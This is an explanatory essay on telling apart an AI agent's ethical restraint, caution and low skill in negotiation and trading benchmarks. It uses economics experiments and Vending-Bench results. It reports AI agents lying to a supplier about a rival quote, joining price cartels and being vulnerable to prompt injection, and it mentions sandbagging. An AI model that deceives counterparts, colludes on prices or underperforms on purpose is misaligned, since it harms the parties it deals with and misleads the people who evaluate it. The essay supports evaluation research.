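# Telling cautious or ethical behaviour from low capability when AI agents negotiate and trade

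## Why one weak result has several explanations

AI agents are language models that work towards a goal over many steps, sending messages, placing orders and using the replies to choose the next move. Researchers and companies test them on commercial work, such as haggling over a price, running a simulated shop or trading assets, and mostly measure their performance in money. An agent with a low score may be bad at the work, or it may be passing up profitable moves because they are dishonest, harmful or risky.

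Suppose two agents each have to buy 100 cases of soft drinks from the same wholesaler, who asks $30 a case but would drop to $20 for a buyer who claims to have a better offer elsewhere. Agent A offers $22. The wholesaler asks whether anyone else has quoted that price, Agent A truthfully says no, and the price stays at $30. Agent B orders at $30 without making a counter-offer. Both agents pay $3,000 and get the same score, though an agent that invented a rival quote would have paid $1,000 less. With a wholesaler who lowers the price for any buyer who haggles, Agent A would pay less than Agent B, who would pay the list price again. We also don't know whether Agent B would lie if given the chance, because it never reached a point where lying would have helped.

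*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier in a simulated business, saying that a competing distributor was quoting a lower price.

### How the tests work and what they count

A model becomes an agent largely through the software around it and a page of instructions. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Under its instructions, it owned a vending machine, had the task of making profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

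Simulations of the same job run faster and can be repeated. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent manages a vending business for a simulated year. The agent's score is its money balance at the end, averaged over five runs. Pricing, stocking, refunds, haggling and losses to dishonest suppliers all affect this single score.

Negotiation tests are narrower. *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, January 2024) describes an early design in which two models bargain over, for example, a rent. Each has its own private table of payoffs, and both score zero if they fail to agree. Every model plays both sides and both starting positions, so that an advantage built into one role averages out. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes a later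 design in which agents can write whatever they like to each other, but only a formal offer, made through a software command, binds them. A program can then compute what each agent gained without guessing whether a price mentioned in the chat was an offer.

Reading the scores requires a few bargaining terms. A party's reservation price is the worst price at which it is still better off with a deal than without one. If the seller's is $40 and the buyer's is $60, any price between the two leaves both better off, and that range is the bargaining zone. The surplus is the total gain from the deal, $60 − $40 = $20, and the price determines only how it is divided. At $55, the seller gains $15 (75% of the surplus) and the buyer gains $5 (25%). *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) expresses the split as the seller's gain minus the buyer's, which is $10 here and would be zero at a price of $50. If the two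 fail to agree, they forgo the whole $20.

If the buyer's limit had been $35, there would have been no bargaining zone, and walking away would have been right. So a high deal rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, counts in an agent's favour only when a deal could benefit both sides. In 200 of the 600 listings that Bergemann and colleagues had their models negotiate, no price could suit both sides.

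The same agents can score quite differently on these measures. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a 2026 study of supply-chain bargaining, agents reached agreement in 99.4% of the negotiations that the seller opened and realised 96.1% of the possible surplus. When the scoring penalised delay, the surplus figure fell to 65.8%, compared with 92.9% for a mathematically ideal pair, because the agents took about three rounds and the ideal pair needed one and a half. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), the agents that captured the most surplus per deal also sometimes held out until the talks collapsed. Averaging over closed deals alone would give top marks to a buyer that took one excellent bargain and abandoned the rest.

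Trading tests usually report the return, the gain or loss as a percentage of the starting money. This result is just as ambiguous, because an agent that left everything in cash and an agent whose good and bad picks cancelled out will both finish near zero.

### Capability and propensity

An agent's capability is what it can do when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical version of this definition, on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A score records what the agent did, so to infer capability from it, an evaluator needs a further reason to believe the agent was trying.

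Propensity is what an agent tends to do when it has several options. Deception is the standard example, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* also uses it. An agent may be fully able to deceive a counterpart but have little tendency to do so.

Two propensities matter most when interpreting a low score. An agent shows ethical restraint when it passes up a profitable move because the move is dishonest, harmful or against a rule, and caution when it does so because the outcome is uncertain or might bring a penalty. Both can produce the same behaviour. If Agent A did not claim to have a rival quote, the reason may have been ethical restraint, because the claim would have been a lie, or caution, because the wholesaler might have telephoned the rival and closed the account.

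*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a propensity alone causes failure. An agent may choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option pays best. A very cautious agent takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, so both earn less on average than they could, even though both may be able to do the sum. Unlike more capability, which never hurts on a task, a propensity helps only within a certain range, and an agent can have too much or too little of it.

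An agent that can't multiply might also take the $10. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote easy questions so that lack of ability was unlikely to explain a wrong choice. They also checked whether knowing about propensities helps to predict success on ordinary tests. They trained one predictor on the abilities each question requires, and another on those abilities plus the propensities that help or hurt on each question. On new question sets, the second predictor did better for 10 of 12 models, by an average of 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On familiar question sets, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The gain is modest, but the tests were mostly exam and reasoning questions, where caution has little room to matter. The researchers expect propensities to matter more when agents work over long periods and deal with others, but they haven't tested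 this yet.

### What else can lower a score

People usually attribute a bad result to lack of skill, often correctly. The agent may have opened with a poor offer, forgotten what the supplier told it the day before, or made an arithmetic mistake. But assuming lack of skill makes it easy to overlook other explanations, especially ethical restraint and caution.

An agent may be generous. A seller that could have got $55 in the example above might settle for $50 because it gives some weight to the buyer's gain as well as its own. Someone who sees only the price cannot tell this from weak bargaining.

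Bergemann and colleagues report a result that several of these readings could explain. Among the five models in their tournament, all from 2025, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash was the worst buyer. It captured 24.3% of the surplus in the deals it closed, while OpenAI's o3, the best buyer, captured 47.2%. Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded quickly and bargained for the fewest rounds, a style the researchers describe as cautious and accommodating. That style could reflect fear of losing the deal, generosity, or poor haggling skills.

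Two other results from the tournament weakly suggest that Gemini-2.5-Flash lacked skill as a buyer. If it had been making concessions to secure agreement, it should have reached agreement often, but it had the lowest deal rate of any buyer where a deal was possible, 86.4% compared with 98.0% for o3. A generous disposition should also have shown when it was a seller, but in that role it took 57.6% of the surplus, level with GPT-4.1 and more than DeepSeek-V3. Neither result is decisive, because sellers had a built-in advantage in this set-up and a model could be timid in only one role.

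A misread instruction can also produce a weak result. A buyer agent told that it may pay up to $60 may treat $60 as the price to aim for. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that an agent that accepts a deal beyond its own limit has failed both to negotiate well and to follow its instructions, so the one event counts as evidence of both failures.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a capable model may fail because the task is ambiguous or because the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, is broken. It can be hard to tell whether the model or its setup is at fault. For the second phase of its shop project, Anthropic moved to newer models, rewrote the instructions and supplied new tools, and the shop became more successful. Because Anthropic made all three changes together, it's unclear how much of the early trouble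 was due to the model. An agent might also underperform deliberately, for instance to appear less capable than it is, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging.

Several of these explanations can apply to one agent at once. A model might decline to lie and also negotiate poorly, and it would then be useful to estimate how much of the lost money is due to each.

### Two opposite errors

One error is to mistake restraint for incompetence. A company choosing a purchasing agent might see Agent A's $3,000 bill, conclude that the model can't negotiate, and buy a rival model that got the drinks for $2,000. It would then have rejected an honest negotiator for one that lies to suppliers, and it would be responsible for the lies. The same mistake has a more lasting effect when a developer responds to the low score by training the model harder on profit. Inventing quotes is one way to raise profit in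 this test, so the training may weaken the model's restraint without improving its honest haggling.

The opposite mistake is to interpret incompetence as virtue, and the score doesn't make this mistake any less likely. Agent B's record contains no lies. A company that takes this as a sign of integrity will keep paying list prices to suppliers who would have accepted less. A developer who believes that scruples are holding Agent B back might rewrite its instructions to allow tougher tactics. Agent B would still make the same purchases at the same prices because it can't haggle, but it would now have permission to bluff if it later learned to.

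For a safety assessor, the reverse error is probably more serious: crediting Agent B with honesty when it never reached an opportunity to gain by lying. The Cooperative AI Foundation raises this worry about experiments on cooperation, where models too weak to pursue a goal strategically can look cooperative. It warns of "false reassurance" if anyone takes the result as evidence of safe behaviour more broadly. The same reasoning applies to honesty in trade. If a later version of Agent B learns to bargain, it will reach conversations where a false quote would be profitable, and it may start to lie even though its propensities haven't changed.

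*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Code of Practice suggests considering propensities as well as capabilities. Propensities are hard to measure for a real marketplace, because an agent there will deal with other companies' agents, whose workings its owner can't inspect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that the less a deployer knows about the conditions of use, the more evaluation has to rely on capability. The buyer in an open market may therefore know fairly well what an agent can do but have only a rough idea of what it will do.

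Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels but showed none of the deceptive conduct of its recent predecessors. It also accepted prices about twice as high as those its predecessor Opus 4.7 negotiated. A reluctance to lie might explain the higher prices, but it does not explain why Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had.

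## What an agent's choices can reveal, in theory and in experiments with people

An evaluator who records only the final profit discards most of the evidence. Comparing each move with the alternatives the agent had can distinguish between explanations that lead to the same total. Economists have a standard way to model this, and since the 1990s they have debated the same ambiguity in experiments where people give money away, perhaps without understanding what they are doing.

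### A model of one choice

Suppose the wholesaler from the earlier example still asks $30 a case but now lowers the price somewhat for any buyer who haggles, and the agent can resell each case for $32. If the agent accepts the list price, it makes a profit of $2 a case. If it makes an honest counter-offer, it pays $25 and makes $7. If it lies about a rival quote, it pays $20 and makes $12.

A simple model lets the chance of each move be proportional to

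exp[b × (profit − w × harm − r × risk)]

The expression in round brackets is the move's value to the agent, which is the profit from the move minus penalties for its harm and risk. An agent with a high w shows ethical restraint, and one with a high r shows caution. The number b is the agent's skill at finding the move that is best by its own weights. If b is 0, the agent picks at random. As b grows, the agent more reliably picks the move it values most.

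If the harm is 1 for the lie and 0 for the other two moves, and we ignore risk for now, the lie is worth 12 − w to the agent. A skilled agent with w well above 5 makes the honest counter-offer and earns $7. An agent choosing at random earns $12, $7 and $2 equally often, so it also averages $7.

Less extreme agents can also earn the same average profit for different reasons. An agent with b = 0.13 and w = 0, careless and without scruples, averages about $9 a case. So does an agent with b = 0.5 and w = 5.3, which is much more skilled but treats the lie as if it cost $5.30. A lower b and a higher w can each reduce profit from $12, and the average doesn't show which one was responsible.

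We can tell the two agents apart by how often they make each move. The careless agent lies 56% of the time, makes the honest counter-offer 29% of the time and accepts the list price 15% of the time. For the more skilled agent, the figures are about 44%, 51% and 4%. Neither making the counter-offer nor accepting the list price does any harm, so the ratio between them depends only on b. It equals e to the power 5b, where 5 is the difference in profit. The skilled agent's ratio is about 12, which gives b = 0.5, and we can then work out w from the ratio of lies to counter-offers. If b is 0, however, the agent chooses at random and every ratio is 1 whatever the value of w, so its choices reveal nothing about its scruples.

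Changing the available moves is a blunter method that needs less arithmetic. The evaluator could rule out the lie by letting the agent send only numerical offers, or make the bluff acceptable by telling the agent that both sides have agreed to a bargaining game where invented quotes are allowed, as bluffs are in poker.

| Average profit per case | All moves available | Lie removed | Bluff acceptable |
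|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, will not lie | $7 | $7 | $12 |
| Chooses at random | $7 | $4.50 | $7 |
| Skilled, willing to lie | $12 | $7 | $12 |

Removing the lie is a safer change than making the bluff acceptable, because some agents might refuse to invent a quote even in an agreed game. Such an agent would earn $7 throughout, and an evaluator who had tried only the acceptable bluff would mistake it for the random agent.

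Lying is also risky, because the wholesaler might telephone the supposed rival. If the lie is the only harmful move and the only risky one, every choice depends on w and r together, and no number of repetitions will separate them. The evaluator would need to add a risky but honest move, or a safe but dishonest one.

### Reading a record of moves

Three rules follow from the model. The simplest is that dominated moves show lack of skill. A dominated move loses the agent money without benefiting anyone it could care about, keeping a rule or lowering risk. An example is leaving drinks in the storeroom while the vending machine is empty, since the agent loses sales and customers can't buy drinks. No value of w or r makes that move attractive, so an agent that keeps making it must have a low b. Accepting the list price isn't a dominated move, because the wholesaler gains the $5 that the agent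 gives up, and a generous agent might want that.

An evaluator can easily call a move dominated too quickly unless they consider a wide range of things the agent could care about. In one part of an experiment in Andreoni and Miller's *Giving According to GARP* (2002), each participant had a fixed number of points, a stranger had another, and the participant chose what every point was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. If the participant had 10 points and the stranger had 130, choosing 10 cents earned the participant $1 and the stranger $13, while choosing 6 cents earned them 60 cents and $7.80. Choosing a lower value looks like a mistake because it leaves both people poorer, but 23% of participants showed they were willing to do it, which the researchers interpret as jealousy or spite.

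Ethics can explain a shortfall in profit only up to the cost of restraint, which is the best profit with every move allowed minus the best profit within the rule the agent keeps, here $12 − $7 = $5. If an honest agent averages $4, it falls $8 short of the maximum. Honesty can account for at most $5 of that, and the other $3 needs another explanation, such as poor haggling or fear of losing the supplier. The same subtraction would give the most that an agent's refunds could have contributed to a low Vending-Bench balance.

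The cost of restraint is only an upper limit on how much of an agent's shortfall restraint can explain. The random agent also falls short by exactly $5, but honesty explains none of that, because the agent lies a third of the time. So the evaluator has to check that the agent keeps the rule, as well as how much the rule costs. They also have to fix the rule before looking at the score, because a strict enough rule could make almost any failure look like ethical behaviour. For example, an agent that thought all haggling was unfair pressure would have a best profit of $2 and a cost of restraint of $10.

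Finally, never misbehaving shows restraint only if the agent could have misbehaved. An agent picking at random among the three moves has a two-in-three chance of not lying in any one negotiation. It would avoid lying in all of five negotiations 13% of the time, and in all of ten only 1.7% of the time. Ten negotiations without a lie are therefore decent evidence against random choice, but no evidence against the possibility that lying never occurred to the agent and it was choosing between only two moves. Proof of ability has to come from elsewhere, such as the $12 that the skilled honest agent earns once bluffing is acceptable.

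### Kindness or confusion

Economists ran into this problem with the public-goods game. Each member of a group privately decides how much of their money to put into a common pot, which grows and then pays out equally to everyone. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, had people play in groups of five and gave each person 60 tokens a round for ten rounds. Each token paid one cent to its owner if kept, or half a cent to each of the five players if put in the pot. Each player therefore earned 60 cents in a round if everyone kept all their tokens, and $1.50 if everyone contributed them all.

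Contributing a token costs its owner half a cent, whatever the others do, so a selfish player who understands the game contributes nothing. Real players typically start by contributing about half of what they have. They may be kind or confused. Because the selfish choice is to give nothing, a confused player can only err by giving too much, so every mistake looks like generosity. A negotiation test has the same bias when its most profitable move is a lie, because any mistake that stops the agent from lying looks like honesty.

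Andreoni took away the reasons for kindness to see how much cooperation remained. In his Rank condition, he paid people according to how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Because the total payment was fixed, contributing could not make the group richer and only lowered the contributor's rank. He treated anyone who still contributed as confused.

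Learning their rank might make people more competitive or help them understand the game, even if it doesn't affect their earnings. So he added a condition called RegRank, in which people learned their rank but kept their ordinary earnings. Each condition had 40 participants.

| Average over ten rounds | Share of tokens contributed | People contributing anything |
|---|---|---|
| Regular game | 44.1% | 72.3% |
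| RegRank (told their rank) | 22.8% | 56.8% |
| Rank (paid by rank) | 12.6% | 25.5% |

The share who contributed in the Rank condition, 25.5%, measures confusion, and the further 31.3 percentage points in RegRank measure kindness. The remaining 15.5-point gap between RegRank and the regular game could reflect either, because the information about rank might have cleared up confusion or discouraged kindness. Averaging each round's shares, Andreoni attributed 43–67% of cooperative choices to kindness and 33–57% to confusion.

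The share of cooperation due to confusion fell from 81% in round 1 to 14% in round 10. An experimenter who had stopped after one round would have concluded that people cooperate mainly by mistake. Testing an AI agent only once on an unfamiliar task risks the same error.

Andreoni also gave the participants a questionnaire, which exposed a weakness in his measure of confusion. One person in the Rank condition had chosen the selfish move for the first half of the game, then switched to contributing everything to "give others a chance". This person understood the incentives, but the method counted the contributions as confusion. Andreoni points out that paying by rank also complicates the game, so his design may overstate confusion for that reason too.

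*Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) compared a game played among people with one in which no other person could benefit from a player's giving. In the first game, 20 people played in groups of four, while in the second, 32 people each knowingly played with three computers. The experimenters fixed the computers' contributions in advance and showed each person the total before that person decided how much to give, so giving could not help another player or encourage other players to give more.

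People contributed 52.8% of their tokens when playing with other people and 28.6% when playing with computers. Houser and Kurzban divided the second figure by the first and attributed about 54% of ordinary contributions to confusion. They note that this estimate could be too high, because some people might have wanted to save the experimenter money or avoid looking greedy, or might not have believed the instructions. It could also be too low, because the computer game may have been easier to understand.

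Because Andreoni's design was biased towards finding confusion and Houser and Kurzban's against it, their agreement that confusion explains roughly half of the cooperation is better evidence than either figure alone.

Andreoni's explanation for why contributions fall over time differs from Houser and Kurzban's. Andreoni found that confusion shrank in the early rounds while total cooperation held fairly steady, and that kindness fell later. He suggested that kind players gave up when others didn't return the favour. In Houser and Kurzban's data, contributions fell from 46% to 14% among people playing with computers, but only from 62% to 51% among people playing with each other. The gap between the two groups, their measure of social motives, grew from 16 to 37 points. They concluded that declining confusion could explain the whole fall in contributions.

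Differences between the experiments may be part of the reason. Houser and Kurzban kept their groups together for ten rounds, while Andreoni reshuffled his every round. Houser and Kurzban's players were also unusually cooperative, so kind players had less reason to become frustrated. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, report a figure in between. They withheld the information players needed to understand the game, so players could only learn by trial and error. Such learning explained 41% of the change in contributions in the standard game, which the researchers treat as a minimum.

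### The case against reading kindness into the games

Later critics think economists still attribute too much behaviour to kindness. Many people in public-goods games are "conditional cooperators", who give more when others give more, and the usual explanation is that they care about fairness. Burton-Chellew, West and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments*, found that people divide into the same behavioural types when they play with computers. Being fair to a computer benefits no one, so people who match its contributions may do so because they think it will make them money.

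This finding is more awkward than the 54% figure because Houser and Kurzban's confused players could have been making scattered errors, whereas a person who matches a computer has a stable strategy that looks just like a moral one. The University of Oxford went further in its announcement of the research, *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), complaining of "too much confidence placed in the results of these economic games".

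Other experimenters replaced the group with a "black box", so that people put money in and saw what came back without knowing that other players existed. Their contributions declined in a similar way, even though they could not have been disappointed in other players. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* acknowledges that both methods may change how people think, because the other players are computers or invisible. Its experiment therefore kept the real game and varied what 616 Swiss university participants learned after each round. Information about their own payoffs made contributions fall faster. Information about what other people had contributed had little or no effect, which is hard to explain if people cut back because others let them down.

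Cooperation does not always fit neatly into "kind" or "confused". When cooperation in a public-goods game is collapsing, announcing a surprise restart can revive it. *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas* attributes this to a mixture of self-interest and irrational beliefs about the payoffs, although many researchers have taken it as a sign of distinctively human sociability. Similarly, an AI agent seeking profit might refuse to lie because it wrongly believes the supplier will remember. Its refusal would look principled but would come from a lack of skill in pursuing profit.

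The critics have shown that people often act in ways that look kind even when nobody can benefit, but this doesn't rule out kindness. Houser and Kurzban's players still gave nearly twice as much to people as to computers, presumably because at least some of them understood the difference and responded to it.

### Is the giving consistent?

Subtracting confusion from cooperation means counting whatever cooperation remains as kindness. In the main part of their experiment, Andreoni and Miller instead tested whether people's giving fits any stable set of preferences. Each of 176 students divided tokens with a stranger several times, and the values of tokens kept and tokens passed on varied between questions. In one question, a token might be worth one point to the student and two to the stranger, and in another the reverse. Each point was worth 10 cents.

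Suppose someone has 60 tokens to divide between themselves and a stranger in each of two cases. In the first case, a token is worth one point if kept and two if passed. They keep 50 and pass 10, so they get 50 points and the stranger gets 20. In the second case, a token is worth two points if kept and one if passed. They keep 10 and pass 50, so they get 20 points and the stranger gets 50. But in the first case they could have had 35 points with 50 for the stranger, which gives them more than their choice in the second case and the stranger the same. In the second case they could have had 50 points with 35 for the stranger, which gives the stranger more than their choice in the first case and them the same. No selfish, generous or egalitarian preference could produce both choices, as long as the person doesn't think it worse for either of them to get more.

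The "GARP" in the title is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which rules out contradictions like this one, including those that involve a longer chain of choices. Only 18 of the 176 students broke this or the closely related axioms, and only three did so seriously. Almost everyone who gave money away did so consistently. About 23% kept everything, 14% always gave both people equal payoffs, and 6% gave the tokens to whoever got more points from them. The rest came close to one of these patterns.

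A test that everybody passes may just be easy, so Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 people who chose at random. With eight questions, 78% of them broke the axioms, and with eleven questions, 95% did. The students' success is therefore some evidence that they chose rationally, though with eight questions about a fifth of random choosers would also have looked perfectly rational.

Consistency rules out random choice without requiring the experimenter to decide which values are reasonable, which is an advantage over paying people by rank. But it can't rule out a stable misunderstanding. Someone who misreads the instructions the same way every time will pass, and the person who matches a computer's contributions might too. Andreoni and Miller's students probably understood their task, because dividing a sum with a stranger is simple. An agent that negotiates with suppliers for a week has many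 more things it could consistently misunderstand.

### Errors that look like caution

Caution can also be hard to tell from low ability. Several studies had found that people with lower scores on cognitive tests are more averse to risk. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, suspected that these people were making more random errors, and that the risk tests made those errors look like caution.

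Researchers often measure risk aversion with a list of ten choices between a safer gamble and a riskier one. In Andersson and colleagues' first list, the safer gamble always paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns on the toss of a coin. The riskier one paid 5 or 60 crowns in the first row, and the larger prize rose to 220 by the last. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should take the safer gamble in the first two rows and the riskier one in the other eight. If this person picks at random with probability e in each row, the expected number of safe choices rises from 2 to 2 + 3e, because an error can make them look bold in only two rows but timid in eight.

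More generally, someone who would make s safe choices out of ten without errors makes s + e × (5 − s) on average if they pick at random a fraction e of the time, so errors move the average towards five. If e is 40%, a person who would have made two safe choices makes 3.2 on average and looks more cautious than they are, while one who would have made seven makes 6.2 and looks bolder. The direction of the bias depends on whether the list puts the person's switch from safe to risky choices before or after the midpoint.

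The researchers tested this on a random sample of people in Denmark, 2,334 of whom completed the first list. About a year later, 1,396 of them completed a second list, in which the sensible switching point came further down. People who did better on a 20-question intelligence test seemed less averse to risk on the first list but more averse on the second. They can hardly have been both, and differences in error rates would explain the reversal.

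In a follow-up, *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks* (2018), the same researchers fitted a model with separate terms for risk aversion and two kinds of random error. Pooling the two lists reduced the apparent link between intelligence and risk aversion but didn't remove it. When they also let the amount of error vary with intelligence, the link was no longer statistically significant, and people with higher intelligence scores clearly made fewer random choices. However, the estimated link shrank by only about a quarter and had already been weak, so a small real one could remain. With the first list alone, the link stayed significant even after the correction, so it took both the correction and the second list to make it non-significant.

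The correction left some patterns almost unchanged, such as the links between risk aversion and personality traits like agreeableness. Andersson and colleagues also warn that some widely used choice models, relatives of the formula for the wholesaler, can underestimate risk aversion when the value of money follows a curve, with each extra crown mattering less than the last. A very cautious person may then see so little difference in value between two gambles that the model predicts a near-random choice. A plain penalty of r × risk avoids this problem but describes caution more crudely.

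### What carries over to AI agents

Language models have already played social-dilemma games of this kind, but the methods rest on assumptions about people. Andreoni and Miller's consistency test probably transfers best. An evaluator could vary the reward for a particular lie from $1 to $20 a case while keeping its harm and risk the same. An agent with some fixed reluctance to lie should lie more often as the reward grows. One that reliably lies for $1 and refuses for $20 either puts no stable weight on honesty or hasn't understood the offers. The human subjects answered eight or eleven questions each, but an evaluator can ask hundreds, using fresh copies of a model with no memory of earlier questions, so very few random choosers would pass by luck.

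The idea behind the two Danish price lists also transfers well to tests of AI agents. An agent choosing at random looks honest two times in three if the menu contains one lie and two honest moves, but only one time in three if it contains two lies and one honest move. An agent that won't lie is honest every time on both menus. Testing with only one of these menus builds the evaluator's expectations into the result.

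Houser and Kurzban's computer partners are easy to reproduce with AI agents, whose counterparts are usually programs already, but the results are harder to interpret. Their method treats giving as a mistake if nobody gains from it, which makes sense for kindness. Honesty, however, may be a rule that an agent follows with any counterpart, human or not. The method would then class an agent's refusal to lie to a script as confusion, even though the agent is applying the same rule it would apply to a human supplier. The comparison also works only if the agent believes that the other condition involves a real person, and a model that suspects a simulation may treat both counterparts as programs.

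Andreoni could change what people wanted by changing what he paid them, and his participants earned $8.68 on average. Paying by rank has no direct equivalent for an AI agent, which gets no wages and pursues profit because it was instructed to or because training inclined it to. Telling the agent that only its rank matters changes its goal, but may also suggest that ruthless play is welcome. Andreoni's extra condition, in which people were told their rank but not paid by it, is therefore worth copying. It cut contributions from 44% to 23%, a bigger drop than the one that came from paying people by rank.

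The lack of wages causes a deeper problem for the choice model. Its formula fixes the weight on profit at 1. If an agent cares only half as much about profit, but just as much about harm and risk, the effect is the same as halving b and doubling w and r. An agent that isn't very interested in the score will therefore look less skilled and more scrupulous than it is, and the evaluator can't tell the difference from its choices within a single task. The evaluator has to change how hard the agent tries, through different instructions or further training, and see whether the estimates change.

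A language model that has misread a supplier's terms may also make the same mistake in every run. The Danish analysis assumes that mistakes are random and independent from one row to the next, so that more choices give a better estimate. When a model repeats the same mistake, more runs make the wrong conclusion look more certain. A single value of b also may not describe all of an agent's moves. A model might be very good at honest haggling but bad at lying, in which case it could avoid lying because its lies don't work.

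The economists who ran these experiments set the payoffs, so they knew what every move was worth. They could identify mistakes and calculate how much a player gave up by being kind. The same calculation is much harder for a business that trades for a simulated year, because each purchase changes how much money and stock the agent has for the next one, and passing up a profit in the first month can reduce earnings in every later month.

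## Simulated businesses scored on profit

Vending-Bench 2, from the start-up Andon Labs, tests agents on running this kind of business for a year. Andon Labs also reads the agents' messages and publishes examples of how they treated suppliers, customers and competitors, so for several models we know something about their conduct as well as their earnings.

### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, keeps stock in storage, fills the machine and sets the prices. According to Epoch AI, Vending-Bench 2 also has suppliers who try to cheat the agent, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. Sales depend on the price, the day, the season and the weather, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unofficial summary. The agent pays a $2 daily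 fee and goes bankrupt after missing ten payments.

Because of the fee, an agent can't protect its money by doing nothing. Its $500 would last 250 days, so it would go bankrupt before the end of the year. An agent too cautious to buy stock would therefore do as badly as one that didn't know how to.

With 3,000 to 6,000 messages in a run, the maximum possible profit isn't known. The closest substitute is an Andon Labs estimate, cited by Epoch AI, that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year. The highest average among the models discussed here is $11,182, or 18% of that estimate.

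This estimate is useful even though we don't know how much a strong operator would lose by being honest. If refusing to lie, withhold refunds or fix prices cost half the available money, an honest agent could still make $31,500. One that finished with $3,000 would have fallen $28,500 short for some other reason. Honesty would have to cost about 95% of the available money to explain the $3,000 on its own. Comparing two models is harder, because a weak operator might depend on lies for much of the little it earns.

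In a multi-player version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay each other. According to TechFeed, the agents know that their competitors are AIs, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine. Each agent has to make more money than the others. Agents can complain to the management about a competitor, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every complaint received the same automated reply and nothing happened afterwards.

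An agent's Arena balance depends on what its competitors do, so it isn't comparable with a balance from the single-player test. News reports disagree about which test produced Claude Opus 5's average of $11,182. TechRepublic says it came from a competition, while TechFeed says it was the average of five single-player runs and puts Opus 5's Arena balance at about $7,000. TechFeed is more likely to be right, because it gives a separate figure for each test.

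### Claude Opus 4.8 against Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports on its testing before release and compares it with its predecessor at two effort settings. These settings affect how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Final balance | Max effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |
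| Difference | $7,945 | $2,184 |

Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 at both settings, although Anthropic reports that it did better on nearly all other capability tests. On AutomationBench, for example, which tests multi-step office work such as updating sales records, Opus 4.8 at Max effort scored 15.5% and Opus 4.7 scored 9.9%. A general loss of ability therefore probably doesn't explain the result. More likely, Opus 4.8 lacked some ability more specific to running this business, or held back in a way that reduced its profit.

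Andon Labs compared the two models' records and found several reasons for Opus 4.8's lower balance. Opus 4.8 paid far more to fraudulent wholesalers, accepted much higher prices from suppliers, and often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced a Coke well above its competitors' and kept it there even when sales stopped, citing "premium positioning". It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes, including biz_state and BUSINESS_STATE.

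The result surprised Andon Labs, so it reran the test at different effort settings. Andon Labs thinks Opus 4.8 scored better at High effort because it retained more information. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. Near that limit, the software around it compacts older text into a summary, which can lose details. At Max effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as it did at High effort, or as Opus 4.7 did at Max, which led to more than twice as many compactions.

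Andon Labs offers this only as a hypothesis, but it fits the duplicated notes, which suggest that the agent forgot what it had already written. Opus 4.8 earned $2,795 more when it reasoned less. Ethical restraint is a poor explanation for that difference, because refusing to lie to suppliers should cost about the same at both settings. It could be part of the explanation if longer reasoning made Opus 4.8 more scrupulous as well as more forgetful. Counting its honest and dishonest moves at each setting would test that.

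### Which failures could be restraint

We can apply the test for dominated moves to each failure.

| Failure | Who else could gain | Could restraint or caution explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying fraudulent wholesalers | The fraudsters | No |
| Rewriting the same notes | Nobody | No |
| Leaving the machine mostly empty | Nobody | Caution, if the agent was short of cash |
| Keeping prices high after sales stopped | Competitors | Only if the agent was keeping a price agreement |
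| Accepting high supplier prices | The supplier | Yes |

The payments to fraudsters are the clearest evidence of low skill. An agent can check a wholesaler before sending money without being dishonest, and a cautious agent would check more carefully. One run of Opus 4.8 sent over $9,000 to a supplier for a "membership". If that was one of five runs at Max effort, the payment lowered the average by about $1,800, or 23% of the difference between the two models.

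Outside the simulation, Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. An agent can ignore such instructions without deceiving anyone, so Opus 4.8 seems to have been worse at dealing with hostile messages in general, and dishonest suppliers send many of them.

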